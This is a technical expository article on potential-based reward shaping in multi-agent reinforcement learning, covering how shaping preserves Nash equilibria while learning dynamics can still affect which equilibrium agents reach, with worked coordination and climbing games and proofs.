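# Potential-based reward shaping in multi-agent systems: what happens to the equilibria and which one is learned

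## Games with several equilibria and the potential-based shaping reward

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer who knows something about the task, such as which region of a maze is nearer the exit, expresses that knowledge by assigning a number to each state. The agent then earns a little extra when it moves to a state with a higher number and loses a little when it moves to a lower one. If only one agent is learning, this extra reward can change how quickly it learns but doesn't change which behaviour is best. Several agents learning at once are a harder case because there is usually more than one stable way for them to behave together. The extra reward preserves all of these stable outcomes, but it can change which one the agents reach.

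### Stochastic games and Nash equilibria

Several agents acting over time are usually modeled as a stochastic game, which Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build from two simpler models. A Markov decision process has one agent and many states. The agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A matrix game has several agents and one state. The agents all choose at once, and a table gives each agent's payoff. A stochastic game has several agents and many states. It has n agents, a set of states S, an action set A_i for each agent, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state s' after the agents take a joint action in state s, a reward function R_i for each agent, and a discount factor γ between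 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy gives an agent a probability for each of its actions in every state, and a joint policy is one policy per agent, taken together. The return to agent i is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and V_i(s, π₁, …, π_n) stands for the return it can expect from state s when the agents follow the joint policy (π₁, …, π_n). A joint policy (π₁\*, …, π_n\*) is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

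V_i(s, π₁\*, …, π_i\*, …, π_n\*) ≥ V_i(s, π₁\*, …, π_i, …, π_n\*) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i.

Definitions of equilibrium differ in the states s at which the inequality must hold. Lu and colleagues require it at every state. A weaker definition requires it only at the state where play begins, so it puts few constraints on what the agents would do in states they never visit. The coordination game below has an equilibrium whose description depends on this choice.

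A single agent in a Markov decision process always has a best return, even if several policies achieve it. Lu and colleagues note that in a two-player zero-sum matrix game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Other games can have several equilibria with quite different payoffs, and the problem of determining which one will come about is called equilibrium selection. Game theorists often mean by this which equilibrium rational players ought to expect of one another, while people who train agents mean which equilibrium a particular learning process ends up in. The two answers may differ, and neither follows from a proof that equilibria exist, a point *DICE* (2026) repeats for teams of language-model agents.

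### A coordination game with six states

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) illustrates the problem with a small game based on one from *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999). Boutilier's concern was that a state is hard to value when it leads to one where the agents must coordinate. The game has two agents, six states and two actions, a and b.

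Play starts in s1, where only agent 1's action matters. If agent 1 plays a, both agents move to s2. If it plays b, they move to s3 and then to s6 whatever they do, for a safe payoff of 9. In s2 both actions matter. If the agents choose the same action, they reach s4 and get 10; otherwise they reach s5 and get −10. Both agents receive the same payoff, so they have no reason to cheat each other, and the only risk is that they fail to coordinate.

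Suppose agent 1 expects its partner to match with probability p. Going to s2 is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, and this beats the safe branch when

20p − 10 > 9, that is, when p > 0.95.

Both branches take the same number of steps, so discounting does not change the threshold. The threshold is high because agent 1 stands to gain only 1 over the safe payoff but to lose 19. If its partner has settled on the right action at s2 but still explores, choosing at random between its two actions one time in ten, the partner plays the right action 95% of the time and agent 1 is indifferent between the branches. With any more exploration, the safe branch is better for agent 1, although both agents would be better off coordinating. For a general safe payoff c, the threshold is (c + 10)/20, so it falls by 0.05 for each unit that c falls.

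Devlin and Kudenko list three equilibria: both agents choose a in s2, both choose b in s2, or agent 1 takes the safe branch. Choosing different actions in s2 is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 could have gone to s3 instead.

The third item on that list needs a qualification which their paper leaves out. A policy covers every state, so agent 2 has some action planned for s2 even if agent 1 never goes there. Say agent 2 would play a at s2 with probability q. If agent 1 abandons the safe branch it can go to s2 and play a, for an expected 20q − 10, or go to s2 and play b, for an expected 10 − 20q. The safe joint policy is an equilibrium only if neither of these exceeds 9, which works out to

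0.05 ≤ q ≤ 0.95.

So agent 2 has to randomise. If it would play a for certain, agent 1 can switch to "go to s2 and play a" and collect 10. A deviation in the definition of a Nash equilibrium may replace an agent's entire policy, so checking one action at a time can miss this. If agent 1 plans to play b at s2 and changes only its first move, it gets −10, and the safe branch looks stable. Leaving aside actions that have no effect, the game has eight deterministic joint policies (two choices for agent 1 at s1, two at s2, and two for agent 2 at s2), and only the two coordinated ones are Nash equilibria.

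Lu and colleagues require the inequality to hold at every state, so the behaviour at s2 must be an equilibrium of the matching game there, even if s2 is never visited. That game has three equilibria: both agents play a, both play b, or both choose between a and b with equal probability. An uneven mixture is not an equilibrium, because if agent 2 favoured a, agent 1 would always play a, and agent 2 would then have no reason to play b. The two matching equilibria are worth 10, so agent 1 goes from s1 to s2. The even mixture is worth 0, so agent 1 takes the safe 9 instead. The full game therefore has three equilibria, as in the original list, but the third is now a precise joint policy in which agent 1 takes the safe branch and both agents would play the even mixture if they reached s2.

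| Joint policy | Payoff | Best alternative for one agent changing alone | Nash from s1 | Equilibrium at every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to s2, same action | 10 | 9 | yes | yes |
| Go to s2, different actions | −10 | 10 | no | no |
| Safe branch; agent 2 has a fixed action at s2 | 9 | 10 | no | no |
| Safe branch; agent 2 plays a at s2 with probability q from 0.05 to 0.95, q ≠ 0.5 | 9 | the larger of 20q − 10 and 10 − 20q, at most 9 | yes | no |
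| Safe branch; both play the even mixture at s2 | 9 | 0 | yes | yes |

After training, two agents that always take the safe branch may or may not be at a Nash equilibrium. Their route alone is not enough to tell, because the answer depends on what agent 2 would do in a state they no longer visit. If agent 2's final policy there is a fixed greedy action, the pair is not at an equilibrium, even if their behavior looks stable.

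Working backwards from s2 to s1 requires choosing an equilibrium at s2 before s1 has any value. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this choice with an explicit selector, a rule that picks one equilibrium at each state and passes its value back to earlier states. In its experiments, the selector picks the equilibrium with the highest total expected value and breaks ties in favor of the one whose worst-off agent expects the most. In the coordination game, this selector would reject the coin toss and send agent 1 to s2. It could not choose between matching on a and matching on b, because they tie on both criteria. A convention or an accident of early learning has to break that tie.

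### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Agent 1's choice at s1 involves two considerations that game theory calls payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent earns more in it. Risk dominance compares equilibria when an agent is unsure what its partner will do, and it is usually defined for games with two agents and two actions each.

The stag hunt is the textbook example of a game with several equilibria. In the version in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, two hunters who both go for the stag get 5 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 regardless, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because each hunter gets 5 instead of 3. But against a partner who is equally likely to do either, hunting stag yields 2.5 on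 average and hunting hare yields 3, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In general, the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game is the one whose action does better against such a partner.

An equivalent test also works when the two agents have different payoffs. For each equilibrium, the test takes what each agent would lose by being the only one to abandon it and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product, called the "Nash product", is risk-dominant. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses this test on a stag hunt where joint hunting yields 2 for each agent, foraging always yields 1 and hunting alone yields r. The product is (2 − 1)² = 1 for hunting and (1 − r)² for foraging. For r = −2, −6 and −10, the foraging product is 9, 49 and 121. The payoffs at the two equilibria are the same in all three games, so a designer who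 compares only those payoffs will miss the growing loss from a mismatch.

The safe equilibrium of the coordination game is risk-dominant in an informal sense, since against a partner who is equally likely to play a or b at s2, going there is worth 0 and staying safe is worth 9. The formal test fits this game badly because agent 2's actions have no effect on the safe branch. Agent 2 therefore loses nothing by deviating there, and the Nash product is zero. At a coordinated equilibrium, agent 1 loses 1 by deviating and agent 2 loses 20, so the product is 20 and the test, taken literally, selects coordination. The risk in this game falls entirely on agent 1's choice, and the threshold of 0.95 measures that risk better than the label "risk-dominant" does.

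In large populations playing games with two actions, evolutionary processes with rare mutations converge on the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it is also payoff-dominant. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) summarises this well-known result and explains it using basins of attraction. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it, and in a symmetric game with two actions the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, likewise counts the hope that noisy independent learners will find the payoff-dominant equilibrium among the ideas that fail.

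The equilibrium that agents learn depends on how they treat risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies noisy learners with an adjustable attitude to risk in symmetric games with two actions. When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, large populations settle in the long run on the higher-payoff equilibrium if their risk attitude is on one side of a critical value, and on the safer one if it is on the other side. When a single equilibrium has both advantages, the learners select it whatever their attitude to risk. This last result no longer holds when a third action is added, at least for ordinary Q-learners, as the next game shows.

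### Learners that miss the best equilibrium

Work on shaping often involves three kinds of learner. An independent learner learns from its own actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint-action learner also observes what the others do and learns a value for each combination of actions. Factorised learners train one value function for the whole team, built from a separate utility for each agent, so that each agent can later act on its own utility alone. VDN adds these utilities together, while QMIX combines them with a network whose output never decreases when a utility increases.

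The first two come from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, who set them to play repeated matrix games with a common payoff. Their learners use a stripped-down form of Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate Q(a) of what action a is worth and, after receiving reward r, nudges it towards r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)), with a learning rate λ between 0 and 1.

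The agents mostly choose actions with high estimates and explore less over time. In the easiest game, where matching earns a reward of 10 and mismatching earns 0, pairs of independent learners coordinate quickly, and about half of the runs end in each of the two equilibria.

The climbing game is much nastier. This is its table of common payoffs, as *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives it, with the actions of agent 1 in the rows and those of agent 2 in the columns:

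| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria without randomisation, (A, A) with payoff 11 and (B, B) with payoff 7. Early in training both agents act almost at random, so each action earns roughly its average over the partner's three actions. For agent 1 these averages are about −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. For agent 2 they are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore come to favour C, and Claus and Boutilier observed their learners begin at (C, C), which is not an equilibrium. While agent 1 keeps playing C, agent 2 discovers that B earns 6 rather than 5 and switches. Agent 1 then discovers that B gives 7 against B, and switches too. They stay at (B, B) because both would have to switch to A at once to get 11, and an agent that tries A on its own gets −30.

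Risk dominance does not explain why the learners miss (A, A). With action C removed, A has an expected payoff of −9.5 against a partner who plays A and B with equal probability, and B has −11.5. An agent that deviates alone loses 41 at (A, A) and 37 at (B, B). (A, A) is therefore better than (B, B) on both payoff and risk. The learners miss it because of C, which attracts both agents early on and from which they can move easily to (B, B) but not to (A, A). In larger games, the outcome depends on the path that learning takes from its starting point, and comparing the equilibria two at a time can give the wrong prediction. A shaping reward acts on that path, so it can affect which equilibrium is learned, for better or worse.

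A second game in the same paper varies the penalty for failing to coordinate. The agents receive 10 for matching on either of two actions, 2 for matching on a third, and a penalty k for mixing up the two good actions. With k = −100, the good actions have low expected payoffs while the partner is still exploring, and the agents almost always converge to the equilibrium worth 2. As k approaches zero, they reach one of the good equilibria more often. Information about the partner helps less than one would expect. Joint-action learners can identify their equilibrium as a poor one, but they still weigh each action by how the partner has behaved so far, so they choose much as independent learners do. Changing how they explored did help. With a penalty of −10, joint-action learners reached a good equilibrium every time when they gave extra weight to the best result an action could bring, scaled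 by how likely the partner was to play its part.

Claus and Boutilier give a convergence theorem for both kinds of learner. If learning rates decay in the usual way, every agent keeps sampling every action, and exploration fades out, the probability that the agents settle on an equilibrium tends to 1. Claus and Boutilier support the theorem with an informal argument and warn that convergence may take very long in complicated games. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and it covers only games with one state and a payoff that all agents share. Devlin and Kudenko later restate the result for individual learners in general, which is too strong. Garrido-Merchán stresses that when interests conflict, impossibility theorems rule out agents reliably reaching a Nash equilibrium if each adapts without knowing the others' payoffs.

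Learners that compute equilibria explicitly also have trouble when a game has several equilibria. Nash-Q, a joint-action method, solves for an equilibrium of the next state at each step and uses its value as the learning target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports Hu and Wellman's 2003 experiments on two small grid games. When the equilibrium values were unique, Nash-Q converged in every trial, compared with 20% of trials for independent Q-learning. When there were three sets of equilibrium values, Nash-Q converged in only 68 to 90% of trials. According to the survey, different agents can update toward the values of different equilibria, and their estimates then diverge from each other.

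### The shaping reward

A potential, written Φ, is a real-valued function of the state that the designer is free to choose. The shaping reward for a move from state s to state s' is

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent itself uses. The agent learns from R + F instead of R.

The form comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studies a single agent in a Markov decision process. Careless bonuses were known to cause trouble in that setting. An agent that is rewarded for progress but not penalized for losing ground can go in circles and collect the bonus forever. Ng and colleagues prove that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, for any Φ. They also prove the converse, that any added reward of another form makes the agent prefer a worse policy in some decision processes, so a designer who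 knows nothing more about the process can safely use only this form.

The reason F is harmless takes one line. Along any run of play s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (The far end has to vanish too, which it does if γ < 1 and Φ is bounded, or if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.) Every policy thus loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not move.

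The coordination game shows why the shaping rewards need to cancel. With γ = 1, a potential of 4 at s2 and a potential of 0 at every other state, an agent receives +4 on entering s2 and −4 on leaving it, whether the next state is s4 or s5. The totals for the three outcomes are still 10, −10 and 9, and agent 1 still needs a partner that matches more than 95% of the time. Without the −4 on leaving, the bonus changes the game. The totals become 14, −6 and 9, and going to s2 is worthwhile when 20p − 6 > 9, or p > 0.75. If the bonus is larger than 9, the safe equilibrium disappears, because going to s2 and tossing a coin there then earns more than 9.

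That might be what the designer wants, but it is a different problem with different equilibria, and anyone who reports the result should say so. F is attractive because it leaves the problem unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko and, independently, Lu and colleagues extended this invariance from optimal policies to the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game. Newer work such as *ARMS* (2026), on automatic shaping for teams with sparse rewards, still starts from that result.

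A Q-learner, however, updates its estimates one step at a time. In a game with several states, the +4 raises its estimate of the move into s2, while the −4, which comes one move later, lowers its estimate of the action it takes at s2. The −4 affects the first estimate only on later visits, so after a first visit the agent has a reason to return. In the meantime, the agents visit s2 more often and get more practice at matching there, or more experience of failing to. A single agent that learns for long enough still finds its one best return, but two agents in a game with three equilibria may have settled on one of them before their estimates are corrected.

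### The other meaning of "potential"

Game theory uses the same word, and often the same letter, for something else. A matrix game is an exact potential game if there is one function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever a single agent changes its action, the change in that agent's payoff equals the change in Φ. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which the two agents have different payoffs. Each cell lists the payoff to the row agent, the payoff to the column agent, and Φ:

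| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2, Φ = 0 | 4, 4, Φ = 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 4, Φ = 3 | 1, 0, Φ = −1 |

If the row agent moves from Top to Bottom while the column agent plays Left, its payoff rises by 3, and so does Φ. In the other three comparisons, the change in the moving agent's payoff also equals the change in Φ. Any agent that improves its own payoff therefore raises Φ, and Φ cannot rise forever in a finite game, so agents that take turns making improvements must stop at an equilibrium. This game has two equilibria, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), and which one the agents reach depends on where they start.

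A potential in this sense is a property that a game has or lacks, whereas the designer of a shaping reward can choose any potential. Garrido-Merchán observes that both involve a cancellation, over time for shaping and across one agent's alternatives for potential games. The two are even easier to confuse in games with a common payoff, because every such game is a potential game with the payoff itself as Φ. The climbing game, which is one of these, shows the difference. Its game-theoretic potential ranges from −30 to 11 over the nine joint actions. A shaping potential is a function of the state, and the climbing game has only one state, so the shaping reward is (γ − 1)Φ(s) whatever the agents do. Adding this constant to all nine payoffs gives the learners no information about which action to take. A shaping potential can influence a choice only if different actions lead to different states,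 as they do at s1 and s2 in the coordination game.

Designers can also use the game-theoretic potential to alter rewards. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) replaces the payoffs of a matrix game with those of a nearby game that has an ordinal potential, a looser kind that only has to rise when the deviating agent's payoff rises. In its numerical tests, agents learn fast on the altered payoffs, but their average reward may drop. One suggested remedy is to train on the altered payoffs only for a burn-in phase and then restore the originals. The proofs for F do not cover this kind of method, because it changes the game that the agents play.

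## Why the set of equilibria does not change

The cancellation that leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged also leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged. If one agent switches policy while the others keep theirs, shaping changes that agent's value by the same amount under the old policy and the new one, so it does not affect whether the switch benefits the agent.

### The proof

Give agent i a potential Φ_i, which may differ from the other agents' potentials. Let the agents follow any joint policy π from a state s; it need not be an equilibrium, or even a sensible policy. Chance and the agents' own randomising produce a run of states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂, … and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … for agent i. After T steps, agent i's shaped return is

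Σ γᵗ(r_t + γΦ_i(s_{t+1}) − Φ_i(s_t)) = Σ γᵗr_t + γᵀΦ_i(s_T) − Φ_i(s), summing over t = 0, …, T − 1.

The potentials in between cancel as they do for a single agent, and the term γᵀΦ_i(s_T) vanishes under the same conditions. That leaves the original return minus Φ_i(s). Different runs visit different states, but they all start at s, so they all lose the same amount. Averaging over the runs, and writing W_i for agent i's value in the shaped game, gives

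W_i(s, π) = V_i(s, π) − Φ_i(s) for every state s and every joint policy π.

Now hold the other agents' policies fixed at π₋ᵢ and let agent i consider switching from π_i to some other policy ρ_i. Its gain is

W_i(s, ρ_i, π₋ᵢ) − W_i(s, π_i, π₋ᵢ) = V_i(s, ρ_i, π₋ᵢ) − V_i(s, π_i, π₋ᵢ),

because Φ_i(s) appears in both terms on the left and drops out. The switch pays in the shaped game if and only if it pays in the original, and it pays equally well. Agent i therefore has the same best responses in both games, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which everyone plays a best response, so the two games have the same equilibria.

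The argument applies to one starting state or to all of them, so it covers both definitions of equilibrium in the previous section. It also holds whether the designer shapes the rewards of one agent, all agents, or each agent differently. The other agents' shaping rewards do not affect agent i's value under a given joint policy, because they enter only those agents' returns.

### The shaped coordination game

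For the coordination game, Devlin and Kudenko use γ = 1 and a potential of 5 at s1, 10 at s2, 15 at s4 and 0 everywhere else. They chose these numbers to encourage coordination. If the potential is also 0 once the episode is over, each route collects the following:

| Route | Original payoff | Shaping on the first move | Shaping on the second move | Shaping at the end | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
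| s1, s2, s4 (actions match) | 10 | +5 | +5 | −15 | 5 |
| s1, s2, s5 (actions differ) | −10 | +5 | −10 | 0 | −15 |
| s1, s3, s6 (safe branch) | 9 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The shaping rewards on every route add up to −5, which is −Φ(s1), so agent 1 still gains 1 over the safe payoff if the agents match and loses 19 if they don't. If it expects its partner to match with probability p, its expected return from going to s2 is 20p − 15. This exceeds the safe payoff of 4 when p > 0.95, the same threshold as before. The final −15 on the first route is easy to leave out of an implementation, and without it the shaped returns would no longer differ from the original returns by a constant.

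The values at s2 fall by Φ(s2) = 10. Matching there is now worth 0, mismatching −20, and an even coin toss −10. If both agents would toss a coin at s2, agent 1 expects 5 − 10 = −5 from going there and 4 from the safe branch, so it still chooses the safe branch. All the equilibria of the original game remain equilibria, including those in which agent 2 would randomise at a state it never visits.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried a deliberately bad potential, which moves the 15 from s4 to s5 and so appears to encourage mismatching. The returns are again 5, −15 and 4, because only the potential of the starting state affects them. Their learners still reached different equilibria under the two potentials. Every route has the same return in both shaped games, so the difference must come from how the agents learned.

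### Two published proofs and a converse

To prove the result, Devlin and Kudenko fix the other agents' policies and treat each policy available to agent i as producing one fixed infinite sequence of states, actions and rewards. Along that sequence, the shaped return equals the original return minus the potential of the first state. If the environment or the policies are random, one joint policy can produce many sequences, and their proof doesn't spell out this case. The same relation holds for the average return, because shaping subtracts the same amount from every sequence with the same first state. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the fixed-sequence argument, first for one agent and then for several.

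Lu and colleagues work with values instead of sequences. They start from an equilibrium of the original game and consider Q_i\*(s, a₁, …, a_n), the return agent i expects if the agents take the joint action (a₁, …, a_n) in state s and follow the equilibrium afterwards. At each state, agent i's equilibrium policy gives it the highest average of these values. Subtracting Φ_i(s) from each value lowers every average by Φ_i(s), because action probabilities add up to 1. Lu and colleagues then add and subtract γΦ_i(s') in the recursive equation for Q_i\*, and find that the reduced values satisfy the corresponding equation of the shaped game. The same policies are therefore an equilibrium of the shaped game. The converse follows from the same argument, because shaping the shaped game with −Φ_i recovers the original.

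This second proof handles randomness from the start, but it compares values only at equilibria. The run-by-run argument proves the stronger result that every joint policy loses the same amount, and most of the consequences below depend on this result.

Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, which Devlin and Kudenko do not attempt. Suppose that the added reward F is not the discounted difference of any potential. Lu and colleagues construct a game in which F changes the equilibrium. At s1, agent 1 either goes straight to s3 or goes to s2 first and then to s3, where play stays forever. The other agents' actions have no effect. The direct route collects F(s1, s3), and the detour collects F(s1, s2) + γF(s2, s3). Let Δ be the amount by which the detour collects more:

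Δ = F(s1, s2) + γF(s2, s3) − F(s1, s3).

If Δ were zero for every choice of s1 and s2, with s3 held fixed, then F(s1, s2) would equal γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1) with Φ(s) = −F(s, s3), which would make F potential-based. Since F is not potential-based, Δ must be nonzero for some s1 and s2. For those states, Lu and colleagues give the direct route an original reward of Δ/2 and everything else a reward of 0. If Δ is positive, agent 1 goes straight to s3 in the original game, but adding F puts the detour ahead by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, agent 1 takes the detour in the original game and the direct route once F is added. For example, suppose F gives a bonus of 4 for entering s2 and deducts nothing on leaving, so Δ = 4. In the original game, the direct route earns 2 and the detour earns 0. With the bonus, the detour earns 4.

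The published calculation leaves out the case where F also gives a reward of k for each step spent at s3. An agent on the direct route then starts receiving this reward one step earlier. Subtracting k from F on every transition corrects for this. The subtraction changes no equilibrium because, for γ < 1, a constant reward is itself potential-based, since a constant potential c produces (γ − 1)c on each step.

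For the converse, Lu and colleagues claim only that there "may exist" a game in which the equilibrium changes, and their example is a single-agent problem with other agents who play no part in it. Ng and colleagues similarly qualify the single-agent converse, which holds "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. In a particular task, many reward changes that are not potential-based can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

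In the coordination game, suppose an uncancelled bonus of 4 is added on entering s2. The three equilibria that satisfy the inequality at every state remain equilibria, because tossing a coin at s2 is then worth 4 and the safe branch is worth 9. The broader set, which requires the inequality only at s1, shrinks. Without the bonus, the safe branch is stable if agent 2 would play a at s2 with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The bonus narrows that range to 0.25 to 0.75. A non-potential reward can therefore preserve a game's equilibria under one definition and change them under another, so a designer who relies on such a reward to preserve them has to check the specific game.

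The theorem has a counterpart for very large populations. In a mean field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the population over states instead of to individual opponents. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) proves both directions of the theorem for undiscounted potentials that may depend on this distribution as well as on the agent's own state. The result also covers entropy-regularised equilibria, in which agents receive extra reward for randomising their actions. The paper's counterexample uses a penalty that depends on how crowded the agent's current position is.

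### Other properties that shaping preserves

From a fixed starting state s₀, one can write a stochastic game as a single payoff table with the agents' entire policies as its rows and columns. Shaping subtracts the constant Φ_i(s₀) from every entry of agent i's table, so everything that depends only on differences between an agent's payoffs stays the same, including the set of equilibria. Except where a source is named, the results below are derived from this constant shift and are not published theorems.

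Trained agents rarely reach an exact equilibrium, but shaping also preserves approximate equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching policy. Shaping does not change these gains, so both games have the same ε-equilibria for every ε. For example, suppose agent 1 takes the safe branch and agent 2 would certainly play a at s2. This is a 1-equilibrium of both games. By switching, agent 1 could get 10 instead of 9 in the original game and 5 instead of 4 in the shaped game.

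Shaping also preserves correlated equilibria, for the same reason. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a joint policy at random and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. In the coordination game, for example, both agents can watch a fair coin and play a on heads and b on tails. Obeying is worth 10 in the original game and 5 after shaping, but the loss from disobeying is the same in both.

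Shaping also preserves comparisons between equilibria. If every agent prefers one joint policy to another from s₀, every agent still does after shaping, so Pareto rankings and payoff dominance do not change. Total welfare falls by the sum of the agents' starting potentials under every joint policy, so its ranking does not change either. Risk dominance is unchanged because it depends on what agents lose by deviating, and those losses stay the same. With a random starting state, the same holds for averages over the starting distribution, because that distribution doesn't depend on the policies. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) covers problems where one agent's reward is a vector with a component for each goal. Adding a potential for each component shifts that component of the return by a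 constant from a fixed start, so Pareto comparisons are preserved there too.

Shaping can change ratios of values and comparisons between agents. Coordinating yields 11% more than the safe branch in the original game and 25% more after shaping, though the difference is 1 in both. Suppose one joint policy gives two agents 4 and 6, and another gives them 5 and 3. The first is better for the worst-off agent. If only agent 1 has a potential, with a starting value of 3, the shaped values are 1 and 6 under the first policy and 2 and 3 under the second, so the second is now better for the worst-off agent. A selection rule that breaks ties by the worst-off agent's value, like one in the previous section, should therefore use the original rewards.

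*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) studies changes that apply a separate function to each player's payoff in each cell of a matrix game. The only such changes that preserve the Nash equilibria of every matrix game are positive affine transformations, which multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add an amount that may depend on the other players' actions but not on the player's own. Potential-based shaping is the special case in which the multiplier is 1 and the added amount is the same in every cell.

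With difference rewards, the added amount does vary with the other players' actions. A difference reward gives each agent the team's payoff minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that in a matrix game with a common payoff this leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. In the matching game at s2, with a as the default, each agent gets 10 − 10 = 0 when both play a and 10 − (−10) = 20 when both play b. Both are still equilibria, but the agents' rewards now differ between them even though the team's payoff is 10 in each. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted the same amount from both.

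### Learning with exact values

The constant shift also leaves many learning processes unchanged if the agents know their exact values. In best-response dynamics, agents take turns switching to a best response. Their best responses are the same in both games, so they make the same sequence of switches if they start from the same point and break ties by the same rule. Processes that use absolute payoffs can behave differently. If an agent chooses between coordinating and staying safe with probabilities proportional to the payoffs of the two actions, the odds of coordinating are 10 to 9 before shaping and 5 to 4 afterwards.

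Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its value fastest. If θ stands for all the agents' parameters, agent i's shaped value is V_i(s₀, π_θ) − Φ_i(s₀). The second term does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. Agents that follow exact gradients with the same step sizes therefore go through the same sequence of policies with or without shaping, and they end at the same equilibrium if they reach one.

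In the coordination game, let x be the probability that agent 1 goes to s2, and let p be the probability that the agents match there. Agent 1's value is

9 + x(20p − 19) in the original game and 4 + x(20p − 19) in the shaped one.

Both change with x at the rate 20p − 19. If the agents start by choosing at random, p = 0.5 and the rate is −9, so agent 1 begins to move towards the safe branch in both games. Meanwhile, the agents may learn to match. If agents 1 and 2 play a at s2 with probabilities y and z, agent 1's value changes with y at the rate 20x(2z − 1). This rate is zero if z = 0.5, and it shrinks as agent 1 visits s2 less often. Whether the agents learn to match before agent 1 stops visiting s2 depends on the starting policies and the step sizes, not on the potential that was meant to encourage coordination.

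For learners that respond only to differences in value, a potential can affect equilibrium selection only through how they estimate those values and explore. A Q-learner's estimates include the bonus for entering s2 before they include the deductions that follow. Devlin and Kudenko add that a change in one agent's exploration also changes what the other agents experience, so shaping a single agent's rewards can change what the whole group learns. Shaping also changes the errors in gradients estimated from samples, even though it leaves the exact gradients unchanged.

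The theorem does not guarantee that this influence is a good one. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) point out in *Coordinating the Crowd* that potential-based shaping does not guarantee convergence to a more efficient equilibrium. If a game has no efficient equilibrium, no potential will create one. Garrido-Merchán describes a small traffic network with two links. One always costs a driver 1, while the other costs a driver the fraction of traffic that uses it. Selfish drivers all take the second link, at a cost of 1 each, although an even split would cost 0.75 on average. The even split is not an equilibrium, because drivers on the first link would rather switch. A toll equal to the second link's congestion cost makes the even split an equilibrium because it changes the game. Mguni and colleagues search for such incentives by simulating how learning agents respond to them. They tested the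 approach with 2,000 simulated agents and on part of London's traffic network.

### Different potentials for members of a team

Agents with a common reward can have different potentials. Their shaped rewards then differ from step to step, but this does not create a conflict of interest. Suppose that in the coordination game agent 1 has the potential with 15 at s4 and agent 2 has the one with 15 at s5. When they match, agent 1 receives a shaping reward of +5 on entering s4, while agent 2 receives −10. When they mismatch, the two numbers swap. Over the whole episode, each agent's return is 5 for matching, −15 for mismatching and 4 for the safe branch.

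In general, agent i's value is V(s, π) − Φ_i(s), where V is the team's original value. When an agent changes its policy, its shaped value therefore changes by the same amount as the team's value. From a fixed starting state, all the agents rank the joint policies in the same order, so none has a reason to free-ride or work against the others. The shaped game is still a potential game in the game-theoretic sense, with V as the shared function. Garrido-Merchán calls the version with many states a Markov potential game and reports that independent agents using policy gradients converge to a Nash equilibrium in such games.

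*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary agent-specific shaping may encourage free-riding or stabilise undesirable conventions. This danger comes from shaping rewards that don't cancel. Potentials can differ between agents without changing the equilibria, though step-by-step learners may still receive conflicting incentives early in training.

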